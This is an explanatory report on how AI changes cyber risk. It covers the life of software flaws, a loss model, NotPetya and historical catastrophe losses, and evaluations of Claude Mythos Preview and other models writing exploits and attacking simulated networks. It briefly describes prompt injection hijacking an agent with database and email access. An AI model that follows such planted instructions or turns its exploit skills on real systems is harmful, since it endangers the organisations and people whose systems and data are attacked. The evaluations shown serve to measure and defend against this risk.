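# AI and Cyber Risk: How Model Capabilities and Exposed Systems Combine

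## What the damage from a cyberattack depends on

Cyber risk is the prospect of loss from attacks on computer systems, such as stolen data, halted production, ransoms and the cost of rebuilding machines. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes that risk in two ways. Language models, the AI systems that produce text and computer code, have become good at finding flaws in software and writing code that uses those flaws to break in. Companies are also connecting AI agents, systems that act through tools over several steps, to their mail, files and customer records, and each connection gives attackers another target.

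Some AI risks grow with use. An attacker can trick an agent into forwarding email only if a company has given the agent access to email, so the danger rises with the number of agents in use and how much they can access. Other risks arise as soon as one model has a particular ability, regardless of how widely AI is used. A hospital that has never bought an AI product still runs operating systems, routers and databases, so a model that can break into those endangers the hospital once an attacker has access to the model.

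AI can increase cyber risk both by making attackers more capable and by giving them more to attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in an assessment that looks ahead to 2027, says AI tools will very probably enable more states and private groups to carry out intrusions, and that the AI being added to the country's infrastructure almost certainly gives attackers more targets. deSouza (2026), who heads Google's security products and so has a commercial interest, makes similar points in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*. He expects models to make exploits achievable for attackers of every skill level, and he warns that companies deploying agents "also create a new attack surface". Specialists disagree over which of the two matters more for the worst outcomes. Weighing them requires knowing how a programmer's mistake leads to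 financial losses.

### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. It begins when a programmer makes a mistake in the code or the maker ships the product with an unsafe default setting. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in encryption software, treats a flaw as exploitable from the code's release until the affected user installs the maker's patch.

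The exact date when someone first finds a vulnerability is often unknown, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on automated software repair. What happens next depends a good deal on who found it. A researcher normally tells the software's maker privately. By industry convention, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026) by the AI developer Anthropic, the researcher then discloses the vulnerability publicly 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the patch comes sooner. An attacker instead keeps it secret and writes an exploit, which is working code or a method that uses the vulnerability to break into a system. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a study by Bilge and Dumitraş of records from 11 million machines. The study found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had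 gone on for between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days.

The flaw usually receives a CVE number around the time it is publicly disclosed. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an international catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw by the same name. The organisations that assign the numbers, many of them software makers, follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). Two of these rules affect CVE counts: a flaw should get a number whether or not a fix exists, and products that are vulnerable because they contain the same code share one number. A single CVE can therefore refer to a flaw in one obscure program or in a component used in many products.

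The maker often releases a patch before the CVE entry is published, but the order is reversed in urgent cases or when the maker does not cooperate. Each user then has to install the patch, and nobody publishes the installation dates. The patch window is the time between when someone could first exploit a flaw and when the fix is in place on a given system. Its length differs for every system, and some systems never get the fix.

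A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when someone first finds or exploits it. Google's threat researchers use a narrower definition, counting only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. By that definition, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) recorded 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a fix, that remains open wherever the fix is missing, so the same flaw can be closed at one company and open at another. System owners can usually install a fix for an n-day, but they have to rely on other barriers against a zero-day.

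Once a patch is released, the danger falls for owners who install it but tends to rise for everyone else, because attackers can study what the update changed to find the flaw. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* describes the resulting race between attackers and owners. Bilge and Dumitraş found that the volume of attacks grew by as much as a factor of 100,000 after disclosure. Owners are slow by comparison. The credit-rating firm Moody's put the median time to patch at 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. The data are from February 2026, and both attackers and defenders may have sped up since.

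In one study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, the median time until someone published an exploit was 2 days, but the mean was 91 because a few very late exploits raised it. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's own data, only 15.7% of the 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation had any dated evidence of a patch. After they excluded doubtful dates, the patch came after the exploitation in 59 cases, by a median of 7.6 days, and before it in 307. But most of the exploitation dates are the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and attackers had usually started earlier, so the 59 cases can't be used as a count of zero-days.

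Most vulnerabilities are never exploited. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports figures from Google's researchers. Monthly CVE disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but the researchers observed exploitation of only about one in 431 of the year's new flaws. They counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, up from 127 in all of 2025, and n-days probably account for most of the increase. The researchers think attackers may be using language models to turn patches into exploits more quickly, but the totals alone cannot confirm this.

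The damage also depends on what a flaw lets an attacker do. Attackers usually want remote code execution, which lets them run commands of their choosing on someone else's machine over a network. Charrier and colleagues found that this was the main purpose of zero-day attacks in 2025, ahead of privilege escalation, which means moving from a limited account to a powerful one. Half of the flaws that Google's researchers judged AI to have found lead to remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. The researchers attribute most of this gap to research teams pointing their tools at infrastructure and sensitive boundaries.

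### Two attack surfaces

A flaw does harm only where an attacker can reach it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as the points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For AI, it helps to divide this surface in two. The existing attack surface is the reachable servers, software and industrial equipment that a company would have without any AI. The agent attack surface is the additional ways in that AI agents create through their permissions, their connections and the software that supports them.

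Some of the risk that agents add comes from ordinary software bugs. Google's researchers counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them from 2026. Half of the 2026 vulnerabilities are in frameworks for building and coordinating agents. So far, the researchers have confirmed exploitation of only a handful. Agents also add a risk of their own, called prompt injection. An attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows the text as an instruction. If the agent has permission to read the customer database and send email, the attacker can use it to do both.

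CVE counts are a poor measure of how exposed a system is. The CVE Program's rules advise against treating a well-documented configuration change by an authorised user as a vulnerability. Letting an AI agent read every mailbox is often such a change, so that permission may have no CVE number even if it is the most dangerous thing on the network.

The same kind of attacker can target both conventional software and AI agent systems. A model that can find vulnerabilities in a mail server can also look for them in an agent framework, so greater model capability affects the risk to both.

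### Four factors

The loss to expect from one type of attack over a year is a product of four numbers:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × reach × loss per victim

Attempts are the attacks that take place, and the success rate is the share of them that get in. Reach is the number of organisations each successful attack affects, which is one if the attacker breaks into a single firm but possibly thousands if the attacker breaks into a supplier whose software they all run. Loss per victim is how much each affected organisation loses.

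Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the same quantity from slightly different factors. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from each successful attack. Their first two factors multiplied together give the attempts above, and their damage is reach times loss per victim. Keeping reach separate is useful here because it depends so heavily on how organisations are connected.

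Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines, and assume that the attack fails if any step fails. The overall success rate is then the product of the success rates of the steps. Five steps that each work 40% of the time give an overall rate of about 1% (0.4 to the fifth power), and raising just one of them to 80% doubles it. If attackers cannot do one step at all, the overall rate is zero however skilled they are at the rest, and a model that supplies the missing step gives them some chance of success. This is why crossing a capability threshold, a level of skill at which a model can do a kind of attack work that earlier models could not do reliably, can have an abrupt effect. Real attackers retry and find ways around a failed step, and Murray and colleagues call the all-or-nothing assumption a first approximation.

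In a hypothetical example, attackers make 1,000 attempts in a year and 1% succeed. Each success reaches 5 organisations, and each organisation loses $1 million. The 10 successful attacks therefore hit 50 organisations, which lose $50 million in total.

| Invented case | Attempts | Success rate | Reach | Loss per victim | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | 5 | $1 million | $50 million |
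| Success rate doubles | 1,000 | 2% | 5 | $1 million | $100 million |
| Reach doubles | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | $1 million | $100 million |
| Both double | 1,000 | 2% | 10 | $1 million | $200 million |

Either doubling alone adds $50 million, but the two together add $150 million. The extra $50 million, beyond the sum of the two separate effects, comes from the additional break-ins each hitting the additional organisations, and there is no principled way to credit it to one change or the other. The same multiplication helps defenders, since halving any one factor halves the total. In practice, a change in one factor also affects the others. Owners who see more attacks may patch faster, and attackers working through the same pool of open servers eventually run out of them.

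AI capability most directly affects the first two factors. Attackers make more attempts when each attack takes less effort, and better exploits let more of those attempts succeed. Capability can also raise the loss per victim by letting attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. Moody's analysts say that smaller companies that had not been worth the effort also become worth attacking as the effort falls.

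Exposure affects the last three factors, which are the success rate, the reach, and the loss per victim. An unpatched n-day raises the success rate even if the attacker is no more capable. Software and suppliers that many organizations share increase the reach. The loss per victim depends on how quickly the victim recovers and on what the attacker can access once inside, which an AI agent's permissions can affect. Dividing a network into closed-off segments, as deSouza advises, reduces this loss by limiting what an intruder can access. The success rate is the factor that attacker capability and exposure both affect, because a break-in needs a working exploit and a system still vulnerable to it.

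Murray and colleagues estimated how AI capabilities affect the harm from cyberattacks, drawing on human experts and on language models playing experts. They estimated that the AI systems of the time raised the expected harm in seven of nine attack scenarios, compared with a world without AI. No single factor accounted for the rise across the scenarios, and they advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their criticism of AI developers' safety rules is more durable. These rules typically prescribe safeguards once a model's test scores pass a capability threshold. But a test score contains no information about who will attack, what they will attack or how the harm would come about, so it cannot show how much a safeguard reduces the risk.

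### The average and the largest event

Expected loss is an average, so it can completely hide the risk that AI brings about a cyber catastrophe, meaning a single event that causes very large losses across many organisations (studies set different thresholds). In the invented example with an expected loss of $50 million a year, there are 1,000 attempts a year and each affected organisation loses $1 million. About ten attempts succeed each year, and a bad year might bring 16 break-ins and cost $80 million. If instead only one attempt in 100,000 succeeded, but each success reached 5,000 organisations, the expected loss would still be $50 million a year. However, about 99 years in 100 would pass without any loss, and the remaining year would cost $5 billion.

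The multiplication also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which isn't true of attacks through one flaw in a popular product. Nearly all of these attacks fail before anyone has a working exploit. Once someone has one, nearly every attempt on a system may succeed until its owner patches it. A success rate of 1% over a year could therefore mean a steady trickle of successful attacks or a few days in which almost every attack succeeds. The second pattern can cause a catastrophe only if the exploit arrives while a shared dependency (a product or supplier used by so many organisations that its failure hits them together) is still vulnerable.

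## NotPetya and the record of cyberattack losses since 1998

NotPetya was malware (software built to do harm) that attackers released in Ukraine in June 2017 through a shared dependency. It is the usual example of a cyber catastrophe, and it predates AI models that can write working exploits, as do most of the other large losses that anyone has tallied. These losses roughly show how much damage attackers could do without AI, and some analysts think they point to a natural upper limit. Whether they do depends on how reliable the figures are and why the losses were not larger.

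### How NotPetya spread

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a tax accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, a case summary by a NATO-affiliated research centre, says they sent the malware out in a centralised update to the program. Companies installed it when they updated their accounting software. Ukraine, the United States and Britain blamed Russia. Russia denied it and pointed out that the malware had infected Russian computers too, Fortune (2018) reported.

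After that, the malware could spread on its own from a single infected machine through a whole network. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) describes how it stole login credentials from the first machine or reused sessions that were already open, copied itself to other machines through shared folders, and started itself there with legitimate administration tools.

If the other methods failed on a target, the malware tried the EternalBlue or EternalRomance exploits, according to Microsoft's *Advanced Threat Analytics security research network technical analysis* (2017). Both exploits attack SMB, the system Windows uses to share files. CCDCOE describes EternalBlue as possibly the work of the US National Security Agency, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked it. By June the flaws were n-days. Microsoft had already released the fix, and the WannaCry ransomware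 had used EternalBlue to spread around the world in May, as Palo Alto Networks (2017) noted.

The patch closed only one of NotPetya's routes, so the malware could still infect a fully patched computer if it had stolen a password that worked on it. Besides patching, Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017) recommended dividing networks into segments and giving each account as few privileges as possible.

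The attackers had a very good exploit, probably written by someone else, but NotPetya was destructive mostly because of exposure. Thousands of machines accepted the same passwords, and many companies relied on the same supplier. Palo Alto Networks saw the malware cross borders inside the networks of global companies with offices in Ukraine. The supplier's customer base also helped limit the damage. About 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine, and firms with no link to the country were at much less risk.

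### What NotPetya cost

NotPetya looked like ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them, but it destroyed the data. The shipping company Maersk had to spend up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of PCs and servers, according to Fortune. When the US Department of Justice charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, it put the combined losses of three other victims at nearly $1 billion. Paula Reed Ward reported in TribLive that a drug maker lost $500 million, the delivery company TNT Express lost $400 million, and Heritage Valley, a hospital system in Pennsylvania, lost about $2 million. Heritage Valley's cardiology, radiology and surgery systems were down for about a week and its administrative systems for a month.

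Even one company's loss is hard to determine. FedEx, which owns TNT, first disclosed a loss of $300 million, but Verisk's *Could NotPetya’s Tail Be Growing?*, a 2019 bulletin for insurers, puts it at about $1 billion.

Nearly everyone quotes $10 billion as the total loss from NotPetya. Ward attributes the figure to an FBI official, who counted 300 victims, which would make the average loss about $33 million. In *Rewriting History*, Tom Johansmeyer (2026), a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher, traces it to the White House and thinks it became the standard partly because the popular media repeated it. He also cites a range of $3 billion to $57 billion from researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, but discards both ends as outliers, leaving three estimates between $8 billion and $10 billion. The lowest appears to be his own, from an off-the-cuff remark at an insurance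 workshop.

The named losses above add up to only $1.2 billion, or $1.8 billion with Verisk's figure for FedEx. But Verisk put insured losses at more than $3 billion, over 80% of it from two companies, so the true total must be well above the sum of the early disclosures. Ten billion dollars is reasonable only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Most of the infected machines were in Ukraine, but most of the cost apparently fell elsewhere. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* treats a loss of 0.5% of Ukraine's GDP as the boldest assumption, and equates 0.2% with about $200 million. On those figures, Ukraine bore between 2% and 5% of the $10 billion. The victims with the largest losses were multinationals that the malware reached through their own internal networks.

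### Twenty-four events and $356 billion

NotPetya is one of 24 events from 1998 to 2024 in the database that Johansmeyer assembled for *Rewriting History*. An event qualifies if it cost more than $800 million in 2025 dollars and affected a significant number of victims. He chose that threshold because $1 billion would have excluded two events. He gathered 93 public estimates from 20 sources and selected one figure for each event. The database also includes events that were not attacks, such as the 2024 outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update.

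| Event | Year | Estimate at the time | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | $37 billion | $73 billion |
| MyDoom | 2004 | $38 billion | $72.8 billion |
| Klez | 2001 | $18.9 billion | $39.6 billion |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $15 billion | $32.3 billion |
| Yaha | 2003 | $11.1 billion | $21.7 billion |
| NotPetya | 2017 | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| WannaCry | 2017 | $4 billion | $5.2 billion |
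| Change Healthcare | 2024 | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

The five largest losses all came from email worms, programs that mailed copies of themselves to other computers. NotPetya ranks tenth, and WannaCry, which infected computers in around 150 countries, cost less than half as much. The worst year was 2003, with more than $130 billion in losses, and 82% of the losses fall between 1998 and 2004. No event since 2008 has reached the average of $14.8 billion.

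The 24 adjusted losses total $356 billion. Another table in the paper groups the events by quality of evidence and comes to $378 billion, but the average Johansmeyer gives fits only the lower sum. Other totals in circulation come from earlier editions. In *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, Johansmeyer (2024) counted 21 events and $310 billion in losses, in 2023 dollars. He added four recent events in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, which raised the total to $326 billion.

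The earlier editions adjust for inflation at a flat 3% a year. The 2026 figures fit the same rate, but with one extra year. SoBig's $37 billion grows to $73 billion after 23 years at 3%, while 2003 to 2025 is only 22 years. The extra year adds about 3% to the older losses, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The headline of Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts losses from state actors at $40 billion, which matches the sum for NotPetya, WannaCry and Yaha, a worm that came out of the conflict between India and Pakistan. The paper doesn't give a share, but this is about 11% of the total. The percentage is low mainly because the early worms caused such large losses. NotPetya and WannaCry make up about three quarters of the $24.5 billion that Johansmeyer records from 2013 onwards. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS2020 Xtreme* (2020) examined a different set of 103 extreme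 losses over five years and attributed 43% of the money lost to state-affiliated actors. NotPetya alone accounted for nearly 20%.

Natural disasters cost far more than cyber catastrophes. Johansmeyer uses a figure of $320 billion for natural disaster losses in 2024, nearly as much as cyber catastrophes cost over 27 years. The slides in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026) give $635.8 billion for the same year. The two figures presumably come from databases with different rules, but natural disasters cost far more by either one. In his 2024 article, Johansmeyer found that disasters from 1998 to 2021 cost about $4.3 trillion, nearly 14 times his cyber total.

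### How good the figures are

The loss estimates for the early 2000s are weak, and they make up most of the total. Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004) reviewed them for the US Congress in *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, soon after the worms had spread, and called the underlying method "basically anecdotal". Most of the published figures came from two firms that sold security services, mi2g and Computer Economics. Both extrapolated from limited data with models that outsiders could not inspect. The firms roughly agreed on some worms, such as Code Red and Melissa, but for SoBig mi2g estimated $30.9 billion and Computer Economics $1.1 billion. For Klez, their estimates were $14.9 billion and $750 million respectively. Cashell and colleagues suggest that the firms may have used different models or set the boundaries of an episode differently.

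Johansmeyer mostly favors mi2g's estimates. They determined or supported the figures he chose for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which together make up 57% of his total. Using the Computer Economics figures for just SoBig and Klez, with the same inflation adjustment, would cut that total by $109 billion. He acknowledges how much he had to guess. For the oldest event, the Chernobyl virus of 1998, he had one source with a range from $250 million to "several billion", and he chose $1 billion.

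Johansmeyer also responds to the charge that the early estimates are exaggerated. If they are, he argues, past cyber losses were even smaller than he thinks, which strengthens his claim that economies can absorb them. That is correct, but exaggerated early figures would also undermine his claim that losses have fallen steeply since 2004. Computer Economics put the cost of all major virus attacks in 2003 at $12.5 billion, partly by projection, or about $25 billion with Johansmeyer's adjustment. His own total for 2017 is about $18 billion, so most of the decline disappears when these two figures are compared.

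His choices among conflicting estimates also make the decline steeper. For the big early worms, he generally took a figure near the top of the range. For MOVEit, a 2023 attack through a file-transfer product, the published estimates ran from $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion, and he chose $1 billion. He has a decent reason, since the higher figures multiply stolen records by a standard cost per record. That method implies that one small reinsurer lost nearly 80% of a year's premiums, and nobody reported such a loss. But nobody seems to have checked the SoBig estimate in a similar way. Robert Knake wrote in *Year in Review* that 2017 would be remembered as the year cyber incidents "started inflicting real economic losses on companies", which is hard to reconcile with losses of $130 billion in 2003.

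Other errors make loss estimates too low. Johansmeyer's figure for MOVEit rests partly on conversations with insurers, who know most about the losses they insure. They put their own losses at about $700 million and the full economic loss below $1 billion. For WannaCry, Verisk found insured losses of only $50–60 million against an economic loss of $4 billion, or less than 2%. For NotPetya the share was around 30%, because the malware hit large companies whose property policies covered business interruption. An event that mainly hit small firms, public bodies or poorer countries could therefore cause large losses that barely appear in insurance data.

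Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. Cashell and colleagues list falling share prices, lawsuits, lost customers and the risk of attracting more attackers. Many victims also don't know how much they lost. Cashell and colleagues cite a 2003 survey in which 75% of the organisations reported financial losses from computer crime, but only 47% could quantify them.

### The losses that the rule leaves out

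Johansmeyer excludes large losses at single companies from his database, reasoning that an attack on one company doesn't necessarily have the wider effects of an attack with many direct victims. The slides list two examples, the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 and the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025. In an earlier essay, Johansmeyer put the Equifax loss at $1.4 billion, well above his threshold.

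This works better for Equifax than for Jaguar Land Rover. When a carmaker stops production, it also stops buying parts, so its suppliers lose money even though nobody has broken into their computers. Cashell and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that an attack on one firm can hurt others along the supply chain, and that those costs don't appear in the target's accounts. Such an event has one victim or hundreds, depending on whether the suppliers are counted.

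The database includes the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which handles payments between American healthcare providers and insurers. The attackers broke into only one company, but the attack was included because so many others depended on it. The $1.6 billion figure is the top of a range that Change Healthcare's parent, UnitedHealth, gave in April 2024 for its own losses that year. It leaves out whatever hospitals, doctors and pharmacies lost while payments were held up.

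The exclusion makes sense for comparing widespread events with each other, but it makes the database a poor measure of total cyber losses. AI could increase total losses without causing a catastrophe. If attackers use better tools to break into a hundred large companies one at a time, the database would include none of those losses.

### Why losses may have a ceiling

Johansmeyer's main explanation for the modest losses is that people can usually reverse the damage. In 2015 attackers cut power to 230,000 people in Ukraine, and it was back within six hours. Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week in 2021, because crews had to replace more than 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers. Most cyberattacks don't destroy equipment, so a company with good backups can reload its data, often at many sites at once.

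NotPetya is a partial exception. Maersk had to replace hardware, and a hospital can't reschedule every operation it missed. Cashell and colleagues expected an attack to have small effects on the wider economy only if it was limited in scope and short-lived. Recovery time is therefore part of the explanation, and recovery can take longer when an attack hits many companies. Restoring thousands of companies' systems at once is much harder than restoring one company's, because they all need the same specialists and replacement machines.

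The variety of software limits damage too. NotPetya ran only on Windows, and its exploits didn't work on machines with Microsoft's fix. Variety gives less protection when the flaw is in a product as widely used as Windows. NotPetya also used stolen passwords, which shows that attackers don't always need an exploit for every machine.

Attackers also lose their advantage once defenders see what they are doing. Johansmeyer cites the political scientist Max Smeets, who calls cyber weapons "short-lived" because their ability to cause harm declines quickly. As owners patch their machines and security firms learn to recognise the malware, the same exploit works on fewer machines each week. But even after WannaCry had demonstrated EternalBlue to the whole world, NotPetya still infected unpatched machines the following month.

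Attackers may also have their own reasons to limit the damage. A criminal who demands a ransom needs a victim that can still pay. A government may hold back because it can't be sure where the malware will spread, and NotPetya itself reached companies in Russia. The Irregular Warfare Initiative, a research group on conflict short of open war, finds that fear of spillover makes states somewhat wary of offensive operations, although it thinks the unintended damage has been limited so far. This is the least reassuring of the explanations, since a government already at war may care much less about spillover.

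### What 27 years can rule out

Even if these explanations are all correct, the record is still short for judging rare events. If a far larger catastrophe had a 1-in-50 chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in 27 years would be 0.98 to the 27th power, or about 58%. At 1 in 100, it would be about 76%. A clean record is therefore more likely than not in both cases. The record is good evidence against much more frequent catastrophes. At a yearly chance of 1 in 9, the chance of 27 years without one would be only about 4%. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year doesn't affect the next, which makes the record look more informative than it would otherwise.

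At the end of 1999, the database would have held two events, the larger costing $2.9 billion in 2025 dollars. ILOVEYOU followed a few months later and cost $32.3 billion, eleven times as much. Even if the true figure was half that, a ceiling on losses based on the earlier events would have been far too low.

Johansmeyer accepts that an event far more extreme than past ones could happen, but he considers it unlikely and would rather see money spent on recovery than on preparing for the worst case. That seems right for ordinary budgeting, but the yearly risk may be changing. WannaCry and NotPetya used a leaked exploit that apparently came from one of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies. If exploits of that quality become much easier to get, the frequency of past catastrophes is a poor guide to the future, even though a company with good backups could still restore its data.

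## Claude Mythos Preview: a model that finds and exploits flaws by itself

The attackers behind NotPetya probably relied on exploits that someone else had written. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that can write exploits with little or no human help. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model wrote some exploits in hours that professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, said would have taken them weeks. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

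Carlini and colleagues work for Anthropic, so they are judging their employer's product. When they published, software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, and the researchers could describe only a few of them. Outside groups have since tested the model and mostly confirmed Anthropic's claims about writing exploits, but the claims about finding flaws are harder to judge.

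### How the model searches for flaws

The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for instance that the program doesn't check the length of an incoming message. It runs the program to test the hypothesis, and revises or drops it if the program behaves properly. If the flaw is real, the model writes a report with a demonstration. A separate copy of the model then reads the report and judges whether the flaw matters, to filter out bugs that would affect almost nobody.

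Reports based on running the program are far more reliable than guesses from reading its code. A standard testing tool can automatically confirm memory errors, and Carlini and colleagues had no false positives among the memory errors reported in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, are harder to confirm because nothing crashes.

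Trying to write an exploit is the surest way to judge whether a flaw is exploitable. The model found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that someone reading the code might have dismissed, because a standard defence normally blocks that kind of attack. The defence didn't cover that part of the code, and the model's exploit gave complete control of any server running the affected file-sharing service. No human helped after the initial request. In Linux, several thousand scans of the core code turned up flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model couldn't turn any of them into a working remote exploit. It did write exploits that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it.

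Automated flaw-finding had already been improving for several years. From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that found and patched flaws in open-source software without human help. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in the database program SQLite before the affected code reached an official release. In 2025, an automated tester from the company XBOW topped the US rankings on HackerOne, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

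That history makes it hard to say how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that Anthropic's partners received up to $100 million in credits to search their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners before they got results from Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. Both are useful because people still have to check the reports.

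### Exploits for Firefox and Chrome

The evidence on exploits is much clearer. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model in February 2026, had found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript component, which runs the programming language of web pages. When Anthropic had the model try to exploit them, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and came close in 29 more attempts. Both models worked from the same flaws, so the difference comes from skill at exploiting them. However, the 181 successful attempts may include many exploits for the same flaw, and the test covered only the JavaScript component, not the whole browser.

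Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, ran a similar test on V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome and many other programs. They gave nine models 41 known flaws along with the patches, so the models were writing exploits for n-days. Each model had three tries at each flaw. V8's standard defences stayed on, including a sandbox that walls off the memory a web page can use so that a flaw in V8 doesn't expose the rest of the browser. They used automatic checks to score 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running commands of the attacker's choice.

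| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the sandbox | Got out of the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each number is a count of flaws out of 41. GPT-5.5, from the AI developer OpenAI, did run its own code on one flaw when the researchers let it work through OpenAI's coding tool. No other public model ran its own code on any flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic publication, reports 21 successes for Mythos Preview after the addition of a second version of the test, in which the software prompted the models to keep going. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and Lee and Brumley checked the records.

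Brumley has warned against extrapolating from V8 to other targets such as web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, with 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and 161 other software projects. Each model was given an input that triggers the flaw and had two hours to exploit it. With the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, GPT-5.4 exploited 54 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Many of the failures may have been unavoidable, since the researchers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws can lead to this kind of break-in, according to Epoch AI.

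The researchers then reran the successful cases with standard defences switched on. Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 of its 157 cases, GPT-5.5 in 21 of 120 and GPT-5.4 in 3 of 54. The other models failed every time. The defences stopped most of the exploits, even those from the best models, and separated the strongest models from the rest more sharply than the undefended test did. In a further 69 cases in the undefended test, Mythos Preview broke in through flaws that nobody had pointed out to it, and GPT-5.5 did so in a further 90.

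### Attacks on simulated networks

An exploit is usually only one step of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in flaws. Its range The Last Ones imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attacker must complete 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes them as a chain that includes stealing credentials and moving between machines, and ends with taking sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

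AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten runs each, luck could account for some of the difference between 3 and 6.

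AISI also has a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished it. AISI explained that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, the first time any model had done so.

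These networks are easier to attack than most real ones. They have no staff or software to detect intruders, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. A well-defended company might detect the attack long before step 32. The model also starts inside the network, so the tests don't cover the first break-in. AISI concluded only that the April version could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

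Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it hit the cap. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after half an hour, but Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well past the two-hour limit. An agent may also give up before it has run out of useful things to try. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (November 2026) studies this by comparing runs that end when the agent chooses with runs in which the agent continues from a summary of its earlier work.

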